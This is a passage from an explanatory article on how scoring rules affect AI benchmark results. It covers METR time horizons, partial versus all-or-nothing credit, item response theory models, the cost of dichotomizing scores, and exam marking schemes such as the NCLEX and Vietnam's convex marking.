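Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. *h* and β are the fitted parameters. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 60 minutes and β = 1, a model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

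A 50% horizon therefore means that about half of the model's runs on tasks of that length match the human standard, not that the model gets halfway through each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

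### The same runs with partial credit

Kwa and colleagues checked how much the conversion mattered by fitting the curve to the graded scores instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes in the main analysis and nearly two hours with the graded scores. The check used a slightly earlier version of the analysis, with a somewhat different set of human times, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference.

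They thought the longer figure was too high because, on most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to achieve than a human-level result in half of the runs. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour problem ten times and scores 0.5 each time. With graded scores, its average is 0.5, which is what the curve predicts for a model with an eight-hour horizon. With a cutoff at the human average of 0.8, its success rate is zero. Both figures are accurate, but only the success rate can show whether a model "completes" the task half the time.

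They also thought that graded scoring made the trend too steep, because the longer tasks are more likely to have graded scores. GPT-3 passed none of the tasks in the two longer sets, so almost all the evidence about its horizon comes from the short pass-or-fail tasks, where partial credit can't help. Recent models get partial credit on the long tasks, which raises their horizons. The horizons of the earliest models stay roughly the same, so the trend line gets steeper.

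This second objection matters more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the historical growth rate, models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would slip by 0.6 years if the true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long. Doubling every model's horizon by changing the scoring rule would move a forecast by only one doubling time, about seven months in their data.

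As Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, graded scoring gets more information out of the eight-hour problems, where most early models almost never passed. It didn't change their finding that OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend.

A change of scoring rule can also lower the horizon. In the original work, a program scored every task. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge an agent's work as a whole, since code can pass its tests and still not be good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes on these tasks is therefore lower than it would be with partial credit, and probably higher than it would be if a demanding reviewer did the scoring.

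### Other choices that move the horizon

The scoring cutoff is one of several choices that affect a model's measured horizon, and some of the others have effects of similar size. A March 2026 research note from METR tested many of these choices, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon, about 12 hours.

| Choice or source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
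| Which tasks are in the set | often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually 5–10% either way for others |
| Errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| A mistake in the fitting, since corrected | up to 20% lower |

In one of METR's tests, the researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was now strictly better.

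A logistic curve gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability, so a few careless failures on short tasks force the fit to choose a shallow slope, which puts the 50% point at a longer task length. Without those failures, the slope is steeper, the 50% horizon is shorter and the 80% horizon is longer. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they don't measure reliability and reach separately. In an earlier note, METR (2026) pointed out that a model can lower its 80% horizon by improving on the tasks it completes 20% of the time.

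The result for public tasks depends on the scoring cutoff. Leaving those tasks out cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from the eight-hour research problems, all of which are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, passed 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

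Each run on these problems gets a graded score before it is marked pass or fail, so the rise in passes could reflect a large or small improvement. If the human average were 0.60 and the older model's runs scored between 0.50 and 0.62, a gain of 0.10 on every run would take it from mostly failing to always passing. The note doesn't include the graded scores. When METR asked about the jump, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thought the result mainly showed how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon.

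In their October 2026 critique, Nguyen and Fithian fitted a more flexible curve that predicts held-out results better. It allows for the flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They didn't dispute the exponential growth. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force the horizons to rise steadily over time.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) likewise found that the trend in time horizons is more robust than their level. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have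 given harder tasks to better testers, which the reanalysis could not test and which might still bias the doubling time.

These later checks all keep the conversion to passes and fails and change only the steps after it. They are good evidence that the trend doesn't depend much on the fitting or the human times, but they don't test whether it depends on the cutoff. The best evidence on that is still the 2025 comparison by Kwa and colleagues, which covers models up to o3.

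### The latest horizons

By spring 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks, many of which have only estimated human completion times. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

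On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that these capabilities are improving rapidly and are harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures, citing The Information. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a change in scoring that doubled every horizon would equal less than four months of progress.

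The update also includes work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The result for the evaluation designs doesn't show whether they were nearly useful or hopeless.

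### Which models change place

Rankings depend much less on the scoring rule. On EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues compared the order of the 19 configurations at the 85% cutoff with their order at the other cutoffs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Cutoff | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the order at 85% | 0.974 | 0.979 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
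| Correlation with the order by average score | 0.916 | 0.909 | 0.902 | 0.823 | 0.753 |

The correlations are high partly because the configurations' pass rates range so widely, from 9% to 55% at the main cutoff, that any reasonable rule would rank the strongest above the weakest. The ranking of close competitors does depend on the cutoff. Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 at the two lowest cutoffs, ties with it at 85% and 90%, and trails it at 95%. GPT-6 Astra is behind both at 85% but level with them at 90%. GPT-6 Sol beats GPT-5.6 Sol by eight points at 80% and loses to it by ten at 90%.

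The ranking is least stable at 95%, where two configurations pass no tasks and the best passes 12 of 77. When most configurations pass fewer than ten tasks, one or two lucky results can move a model several places.

The rankings change most when the average score replaces the pass rate. GPT-6 Sol in the Qwen Code harness ranks eighth by pass rate but seventeenth by average score. It is joint tenth at the 75% cutoff, so its low average must come from runs that scored far below 75%. A likely cause is files in the wrong format, which score 0. GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Codex harness moves slightly in the other direction, from tenth by pass rate to eighth by average score.

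Which ranking is more useful depends on what happens after a run fails. If a user can see at once that a file is broken and ask for another, a run that scores 0% is little worse than a near miss. It may even be better, since a flawed but plausible report takes longer to check. If the agent works unattended and another program needs the file, the average is a better indicator of the risk.

In BlenderWorld, strict and proportional scoring rank the 13 models in the same order, except that two neighbouring pairs swap places. GLM-5.3-Flash has a higher proportional score than Grok-4.6 (64.8% to 61.4%) but fully completes 14 tasks to Grok's 15. Qwen3.8-27B has a higher proportional score than Kimi-K3 (50.0% to 47.9%) but fully completes three tasks to Kimi's four. Each swap depends on a single task, so neither is good evidence that one model is better at finishing work.

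BlenderWorld's leaderboard averages the proportional score with a rating of visual quality. Across 2,899 individual outputs, the two have a rank correlation of only 0.63, since a scene can follow its instructions and look poor. Yet when Fang and colleagues varied the weighting from entirely the proportional score to entirely visual quality, only Grok-4.6 and Opus 4.8 swapped ranks. Large differences between the two scores on single outputs mostly average out over 223 tasks. A ranking of models can therefore be robust even when the scoring rule matters a great deal for judging a single output.

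### Which score gives earlier warning

People who monitor AI often want advance warning that a model will soon be able to do a whole job. A strict score is poorly suited to giving it because the score stays near zero until models are already quite good. The models in BlenderWorld are mostly contemporaries, but they vary widely in ability. From MiniMax-M3 to Seed2.1pro, the proportional score rises from 29% to 55%, while full completions rise from one task to eight. From Seed2.1pro to GPT-6 Astra, the proportional score rises by another 32 points, while full completions rise to 94.

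METR's results on the eight-hour research problems followed a similar pattern. Kwa and colleagues report success rates of 0% for GPT-4o, 11% for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 40% for o3. Someone tracking only passes would have had little warning of o3's result. Graded scores could have shown whether the earlier models were approaching the human average.

Partial credit gives an earlier sign of progress than all-or-nothing scoring, but it is harder to use to predict when agents will complete whole tasks. One way to estimate the rate of complete success is to raise the proportional score to the power of the number of criteria. This gives too low a forecast when failures on different criteria tend to occur together, as it did for Opus 5 on BlenderWorld. The first complete successes therefore come sooner than the average score suggests.

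Partial credit can also give false alarms. Opus 5 meets 88% of BlenderWorld's criteria about function, which include editable files and correct settings, but only 66% of those about physics, such as whether objects touch and support each other. A model could raise its proportional score by perfecting the first kind and still fail every task that depends on the second. Separate scores for each type of criterion would reveal this. GPT-6 Astra meets more than 80% in every category, which helps explain why it completes many more tasks.

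The count of near misses, tasks where the agent failed only one criterion, is a useful intermediate measure because it ignores credit for scattered easy criteria. If GPT-6 Astra's successor fixed half of Astra's 64 near misses and lost nothing elsewhere, full completions would rise from 42% to 57% of tasks. For Opus 5, the same improvement would raise them from 26% to about 37%. These projections can't be calculated from either the strict score or the average. They are not forecasts, since the last criterion may be the hardest.

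## How examinations and psychometrics treat partly correct answers

Examiners chose between partial credit and all-or-nothing marking long before AI researchers did. Psychometrics, the statistical study of tests, offers ways to work out the drawbacks of each choice. Its main framework, *item response theory*, treats a score as evidence of an ability that nobody can observe directly. It estimates how that ability affects the chance of each possible score on a question, or *item*.

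### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

The simplest version, the Rasch model, is for items that are either right or wrong. It gives each person an ability θ and each item a difficulty β on the same scale. *Better climate action through the right knowledge*, which applies the model to a test of what people know about climate action, gives the chance of a right answer as

P(right) = e^(θ − β) / (1 + e^(θ − β))

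A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is 73% if the person's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above and 27% if it is one unit below. METR's time horizon comes from the same kind of curve, with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task as its difficulty.

Many test designers add a second number for each item, its *discrimination*, *a*, which multiplies θ − β. With a discrimination of 2, a person one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit below has a 12% chance. The item therefore separates the two people better than an ordinary Rasch item does.

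Because item difficulty and candidate ability are measured on the same scale, examiners can compare candidates who answered different questions. Raw percentages don't allow this, since 60% on a hard paper may take more ability than 70% on an easy one.

### Items with a middle score

Suppose the housebound question in the data-dictionary task earned 0 for no correct codes, 1 for some and 2 for all eight. The second mark might take much more ability to earn than the first, so the two marks need not represent equal steps in ability. Human judgements raise the same problem. In one UK clinical examination for doctors, examiners rate candidates "Clear Fail", "Fail", "Pass" or "Clear Pass", which conventionally count as 1, 2, 3 and 4. According to *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, there is no statistical basis for treating those ratings as evenly spaced.

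Two standard models estimate the spacing from the data. Samejima's graded response model (1969) uses one logistic curve for each cutoff. For an item with scores from 0 to *m*,

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

P(score = *k*) = P(score ≥ *k*) − P(score ≥ *k* + 1)

Here *b*ₖ is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of scoring *k* or more. Everyone scores at least 0 and nobody scores above *m*, so the first probability is 1 when *k* = 0 and 0 when *k* = *m* + 1.

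Masters's partial credit model (1982) compares each score with the one just below it:

log(P(score = *k*) / P(score = *k* − 1)) = θ − δₖ

In this model, δₖ is the ability θ at which scores of *k* and *k* − 1 are equally likely. A score of 0 has a weight of 1, and each higher score *k* has a weight of e^(*k*θ − (δ₁ + … + δₖ)). The probability of a score is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

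Suppose a person of ability 1 answers an item scored 0, 1 or 2, with thresholds at −1 and 1. Masters's model gives the three scores weights of 1, e² and e², or 1, 7.39 and 7.39. Dividing each weight by their sum, 15.78, gives probabilities of 6%, 47% and 47%. In Samejima's model with *a* = 1, the person has an 88% chance of scoring at least 1 and a 50% chance of scoring 2, so the chance of scoring exactly 1 is 38%.

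| Ability | Samejima: chance of 0, 1, 2 | Masters: chance of 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50%, 38%, 12% | 47%, 47%, 6% |
| 0 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 21%, 58%, 21% |
| 1 | 12%, 38%, 50% | 6%, 47%, 47% |

The columns differ because a threshold of 1 means something different in each model. With real data, each model would have its own thresholds.

Masters's model gives two people the same ability estimate if they answer the same items and get the same total, however their marks are spread across the items. Items can have different numbers of levels, and the model can also measure things other than people. *Constructing indices representing supportiveness of the physical environment for walking* uses it to rate street segments.

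### What a pass-or-fail score loses

*Item information* measures how precisely an item locates a person of a given ability. The standard error of a person's estimated ability is approximately one over the square root of the total information from all the items in the test. A Rasch item scored right or wrong has information P × (1 − P), where P is the person's chance of success, and this peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%. In Masters's model, an item's information at a given ability is the variance of its score.

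The table takes the three-level item above and shows what happens if the examiner gives credit only for a score of 2.

| Ability | Information, graded 0, 1, 2 | Information, full marks or nothing | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 17% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 36% |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 95% |

All-or-nothing scoring loses almost no information about strong test-takers, because they rarely score 0 and it still separates a 1 from a 2. For weak test-takers, it discards most of the evidence. At an ability of −1, a test of 20 such items has a standard error of 0.37 with graded scoring and 0.61 with all-or-nothing scoring. An examiner would need 55 all-or-nothing items to match the precision of the 20 graded ones.

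*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) contains the best-known result about this loss. Researchers often divide people into "high" and "low" groups at the median of some measure. If that measure and another are normally distributed and have a correlation of *r*, the split reduces the correlation to about 0.80*r*. For a cut at any point, the correlation is multiplied by *h*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of people on one side of the cut and *h* is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. At the median, this is 0.399/0.5, or 0.798.

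Cohen expressed the loss as a reduction in sample size. With a true correlation of 0.30 and 80 people, a study has a 78% chance of detecting the relationship. Splitting one measure at its median lowers the chance to 57%, the same as for a study of 50 people that used the full scores, so the split is equivalent to discarding 38% of the sample. Splitting both measures at their medians is equivalent to discarding 60%.

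The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. When the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, the correlation is multiplied by 0.66, and the effective loss is 55% of the sample. Strict scoring on a hard benchmark often puts the cut further out. If only 10% of attempts pass, and the quality of attempts is roughly normally distributed, the multiplier is 0.58, so a correlation of 0.50 between quality and some other measure would appear as 0.29.

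*On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the problem with splitting scores at the median using four people, A, B, C and D, in order of their scores. B and C are close together on either side of the median. The split treats B as equal to A, who scored much lower, and as different from C, who scored nearly the same.

They also showed that splitting can create a false finding. In one of their simulated examples, two measures both correlated with an outcome, but the second added nothing once the analysis allowed for the first. After they split both measures at the median, the second appeared to have a significant effect. The high-or-low version of the first measure explained less of the outcome than the full version had, so the second appeared to explain some of what was left.

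### When extra score levels add noise

More scoring levels are not always better. According to MacCallum and colleagues, the detail that yes-or-no scoring discards is mere error only if the thing being measured is truly yes-or-no. Some criteria are, such as whether a summary uses the right currency. *Developing a shortened version of the dementia knowledge assessment scale (DKAS-TC)* tries two approaches on a questionnaire whose items score 0, 1 or 2. One analysis keeps the middle score, and the other counts partly correct answers as wrong, on the assumption that factual questions about dementia have no partly correct answer.

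Cohen argued that splitting a crude measure leaves its original error in place and adds more, so he rejected the common defence that such a measure is too crude to justify a fine scale. Experiments with multiple-choice tests support him. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) controlled how much partial information people had about each question. Scoring methods that used this information were more reliable than right-or-wrong scoring, and a second experiment with vocabulary questions gave the same result.

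Splitting a scale into two categories can help when graders are reliable at only one end of it. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examines a scale of how well patients respond to lithium. In simulations, a split near one end detected associations more often than the full scale when reliability was uneven, but the full scale did better when reliability was even. Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, also allows splitting when scores are highly skewed or have a nonlinear relationship with the other variable. Benchmark scores can be highly skewed because weak models' scores cluster near zero.

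In Masters's model, a middle level can add little information. If the thresholds of the three-level item are reversed, so that δ₁ is 1 and δ₂ is −1, a person of ability 0 has a 42% chance of scoring 0, 16% of scoring 1 and 42% of scoring 2. Because few people at that ability get the middle score, all-or-nothing scoring keeps 87% of the information there, compared with 63% for the original item.

A middle score is also misleading if people can earn it without the ability being tested. On one question in *INPRESS*, a survey of clinical knowledge with 303 respondents, the average score was 0.82 when respondents got credit for each correct option they ticked, but 0.16 when they lost marks for wrong ticks. The first score mostly measured willingness to tick boxes, a problem that exclusivity criteria address in a rubric.

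The number of marks an item carries is a separate choice. *Chapter 12 Partial Credit Models*, from an online course in educational measurement, says that test writers often give more marks to items that are harder, take longer or have more distinguishable levels. It recommends instead giving more marks to items that discriminate better. Extra marks on a hard multiple-choice question, for example, would mostly reward luck, because many of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

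The chapter's worked example suggests that the exact weights may not matter much. About 5,000 students rated how well informed they were on seven global issues, from 0 to 3. When a model estimated the weights from the data, the top answer on hunger was worth nearly twice as much as the top answer on climate change, although the items were about equally difficult. Yet the test's reliability was only slightly higher with the estimated weights (0.88) than with equal ones (0.86). But these seven items were all good, and weights could matter more in a rubric that mixes central requirements with trivial ones.

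### Why the criteria in one task are not separate items

Fitting a Rasch model to a benchmark with every criterion as an item would conflict with an assumption of item response models called *local independence*. Under this assumption, once we know a person's ability, knowing their result on one item doesn't help us predict their result on another. Criteria within a task usually lack this independence because one mistake can cause several failures. An agent that misreads the file may fail five criteria at once, however able it is in general.

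Treating verdicts on the same task as independent makes the results look too precise. Suppose a benchmark has 70 tasks with 11 criteria each, and verdicts within a task have a correlation of 0.3 after allowing for ability. The variance of the average is then 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 times what it would be for independent verdicts. The 770 verdicts contain as much information as about 190 independent ones, and the true standard error is twice the one calculated by assuming independence.

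The tests in Germany's National Educational Panel Study include items with several yes-or-no subtasks. Haberkorn, Pohl and colleagues explain in *Scoring of Complex Multiple Choice Items in NEPS Competence Tests* that analysts usually handle dependence between subtasks by combining them into one graded item and fitting a partial credit model. The dependence then affects only that item's thresholds. If test-takers always get two subtasks both right or both wrong, a combined score of 1 never occurs, and the model treats the pair as a single requirement worth two marks.

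### Compensatory and conjunctive rules

An examination board also has to decide who passes. Under a *compensatory* rule, strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Under a *conjunctive* rule, the candidate must reach a minimum in every part. If the pass mark is 50, a candidate with 70 on the written paper and 40 on the practical passes under the compensatory rule and fails under the conjunctive rule. Across criteria, proportional scoring is compensatory and strict scoring is conjunctive. EverydayBench's pass rule combines the two by requiring a minimum average and a minimum in every part.

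A conjunctive rule, which requires candidates to pass every part, wrongly fails many competent candidates unless resits are allowed. A competent candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent parts will pass all five only 77% of the time. A compensatory rule, which lets high marks in one part offset low marks in another, can pass someone with a dangerous gap in one area.

A test can also use different rules at different levels, as the US nursing licence examination, the NCLEX, does. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) used to mark every response right or wrong. Houchen (2021), in *Next Generation NCLEX Updates*, who chaired its examination committee, proposed three ways of giving partial credit on new questions about clinical judgement:

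- If candidates may select any number of options, they gain a point for each correct option and lose one for each wrong option, with a minimum score of 0. Someone who ticks all six options when three are correct gets 3 − 3 = 0.
- If the question says how many options to select, candidates gain a point for each correct one and lose nothing for wrong ones. They can't tick everything, so a penalty is less necessary.
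- If two parts of an answer are linked, candidates get a point only for a correct pair. For example, they might have to say which order a nurse should question and which of the patient's conditions is the reason. The right order with the wrong reason earns nothing.

The third method is conjunctive within a pair, while the points from different pairs add up.

The new rules took effect on 1 April 2023. NCSBN's *Next Generation NCLEX News* (2023) says that partial credit measures more precisely than sorting answers into "all correct" and "all incorrect". That fits the information table above, particularly for an exam like the NCLEX, which chooses questions to match each candidate's ability. Much of the exam did not change, since the shortest version under Houchen's design has 52 ordinary knowledge questions and 18 case-study questions.

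The final result is still a pass or a fail. NCSBN (2022) kept the existing passing standard, but the new scoring rule made it harder to set one. In the usual method, experts judge how a minimally competent nurse would do on each question. NCSBN's *In Focus* (2023) explains that this method was meant for right-or-wrong questions, so the council added two others. NCSBN (2023) reported that more candidates passed in the first three months, but partial credit may not be the reason, because the content and question types changed at the same time.

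### Vietnam's convex marking

Some examiners use convex marking. One scoring rule that schools can choose on Pearson's testing platform gives 0, 1 or 2 points for one, two or three correct parts. Vietnam applies a steeper rule to its national school-leaving examination, which 1.13 million candidates took in 2025.

Since 2025, most subjects in that examination have included four questions with four true-or-false statements each. These four questions carry 4 of the 10 marks. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on THPT-Ladder, a benchmark of 632 questions from 21 official exams in 11 subjects. They marked the models' answers by the education ministry's rules and compared the scores with those the models would get under proportional credit.

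| Correct statements | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official mark | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Proportional mark | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Chance when guessing | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

The last row gives the score floor. A candidate who tosses a coin for every statement can expect (4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00)/16, or about 0.306 marks per question. Proportional marking would give 0.50 and strict marking 0.06. The 0.306 floor is higher than the 0.25 that a guesser can expect on a one-mark question with four options.

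Guessers who know the patterns in the answer key can do even better. Nguyen and colleagues found that someone who answered "true, true, false, false" to every question, without reading any of them, would outscore random guessing on 18 of 20 exams. This pattern was correct for 14.5% of questions, compared with 6.25% if all patterns were equally common. In all 96 published mathematics questions, the first statement was true.

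All eight models got less than proportional credit, by between 0.020 and 0.159 marks per question.

| Model | Statements correct | Official mark per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.5% | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.6% | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 0.830 | 0.066 |
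| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.2% | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.6% | 0.597 | 0.159 |

Weaker models mostly lose more, but how errors are spread also matters. Qwen3.5-27B got every statement right on 81.0% of the questions, compared with the 73.5% expected if its errors were independent. Claude Sonnet 5 judged more statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B but got a slightly lower official mark. Their official marks differ by about a quarter of a mark over all 84 questions of this type, too little to show which model is better.

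At Sonnet 5's accuracy, the official mark could range from 0.869, if no question had more than one error, to 0.932, if the errors fell on as few questions as possible. Sonnet 5 scored 0.881, near the bottom of that range, so its errors were spread across many questions. Under strict scoring, the range at the same accuracy would be much wider, from 74% to 93%.

Because the ministry publishes candidates' marks, Nguyen and colleagues could also rank the models against people. On the 2025 History exam, Qwen3.5-27B was at the 90th percentile of 481,293 candidates with proportional credit and at the 77th with official marking. Many candidates' marks are close together, so near the median a step of 0.25 moves a candidate several percentiles.

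The drop of 13 places shows how misleading it is to mark a model by one rule and compare it with people marked by another. It doesn't measure how severe convex marking is, because the candidates' marks came from the official rule in both comparisons. If the ministry had given everyone proportional credit, the candidates' marks would have risen too, and the model might not have been at the 90th percentile.

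The 2026 Biology exam shows how much the spread of errors can matter. Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed string of answers chosen without regard to the questions each got 11 of the 16 statements right.

| | Correct statements on the four questions | Official marks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.50 + 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Fixed string | 2, 4, 1, 4 | 0.25 + 1.00 + 0.10 + 1.00 | 2.35 |

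Proportional marking would give both the fixed string and the model 2.75. Masters's partial credit model would also give them the same ability estimate if the score on each question were the number of correct statements. Strict marking would give the fixed string 2 and the model 0. The possible official marks for 11 correct statements range from 1.75, the model's mark, to 2.50.

Nguyen and colleagues defend convex marking as a way for an institution to withhold credit for knowledge it can't rely on. In this case, convex marking gave the higher mark to answers that involved no knowledge. That was luck on four questions, and over a whole exam convex marking rewards guessing less than proportional marking does. But with so few questions, a complete answer is weak evidence of reliable knowledge, because guessing will produce one in sixteen 1 time on average.

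### Half credit for multiple-answer questions

According to *Defining a Partial Credit Scoring Model for Multiple Response Test Items*, researchers have proposed several methods over the decades for scoring questions with more than one correct option, but none has become standard.

The choice between all-or-nothing scoring and partial credit can change which AI model scores higher. In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) tested nine models on questions from the exams of 16 actuarial associations. In 1,149 of the questions, the model reads a long description of an insurance business and selects two or more correct statements. The main results count an answer as correct only if it includes every correct option and no others. They then rescored the answers with half credit for partly correct selections.

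| Model | Exact match | With half credit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.3% | 64.3% | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.5% | 69.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 44.6% | 62.1% | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.9% | 58.1% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.3% | 57.5% | 14.2 |

GPT-5.5's lead of 0.8 points under exact match could easily be chance. With half credit, Gemini leads by 5.2 points, which is less likely to be chance. Five people with actuarial training averaged 79.6% under exact match on a sample of 100 of these questions, higher than any model scored even with half credit.

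The gains also show what kind of mistake each model makes. Assuming every partly correct answer earned exactly half a mark, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers and 28% of Gemini's were partly correct. These made up about 37% of the answers GPT-5.5 got wrong under exact match and 63% of those Gemini got wrong. Chen, Lin and Xu concluded that models leave out correct options more often than they choose wrong ones, but by this calculation that is true of Gemini and probably not of GPT-5.5.

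The models had been told that a missing or extra option would earn zero. Under that rule, including an option that is 60% likely to be correct makes sense, because leaving it out is more likely to make the answer wrong. If a partly correct selection earned half credit and a selection with a wrong option earned nothing, leaving that option out could be better. The rescored figures therefore show how the existing answers score under a different rule, but the models might have answered differently if they had been told about it.

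### Changing the instructions as well as the marks

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) avoids this problem by telling models how to respond under each rule. It tests 31 models on three sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, using six scoring schemes from education research. The table shows how closely each scheme's ranking of the models matched their ranking by accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions. Here *n* is the number of options.

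| Scheme | Scoring rule | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with reworded instructions | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.93 |
| Confidence levels | low: 1 or 0; medium: 2 or −2; high: 3 or −6 | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(*n* − 1) if wrong, 0 for no answer | 0.94 |
| Probabilities for every option | Brier score | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | less credit for each extra attempt | 0.86 |
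| Elimination | share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one is | 0.80 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 1/(*n* − 1) for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence levels changed the ranking no more than rewording the instructions did. Elimination scoring, which gives partial credit for ruling out wrong options, changed it most. On a four-option question, a model that rules out two wrong options gets two-thirds of a mark even if it can't choose between the other two.

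Part of the change probably has little to do with partial knowledge. Most of the stronger models score between 96% and 98% on ARC, so small differences can move a model many places. Some models also seem to have had trouble with the required format. GLM-4.6 scored 97% on accuracy but 48% when it had to give probabilities, and fell from 14th place to 30th. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 89% to zero.

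The schemes can reveal abilities that accuracy misses. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5.2 ranked 18th by accuracy, with 39%. When it could keep answering after being told it was wrong, it scored 83% and ranked third. This scheme often agreed best with LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the models they prefer. It also uses the most input tokens, with a median of about 46,000 per SuperGPQA question, compared with 1,600 for ordinary accuracy.

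*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, recommends right-or-wrong scoring for human exams with one right answer per question. It argues that a scoring rule for exams should be transparent and easy to calculate, and that giving credit for a wrong choice makes little sense. It also warns that courts in some countries, such as Germany, may not accept penalty marks. A benchmark has no candidates who could appeal their marks, so its designers are freer to use a complicated rule if it measures something useful.

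## What partial credit should reward

The argument for strict scoring is that failing one essential requirement can make a whole piece of work useless. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives this reason for passing a response only if it meets every criterion. It contains 1,329 requests, in 12 languages, that an office worker might make of an AI assistant. The argument for partial credit is that a person can often finish nearly complete work faster than they could redo it, and that repeated scores of zero don't show whether a model is getting closer to succeeding.

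Strict scoring makes sense if every criterion is essential and the user can't easily find and repair a fault. Partial credit makes sense if the missing part is small compared with the rest and the score rises with the value of the work already done. Whether these conditions hold varies a lot from task to task.

### A proof, a patch and an itinerary

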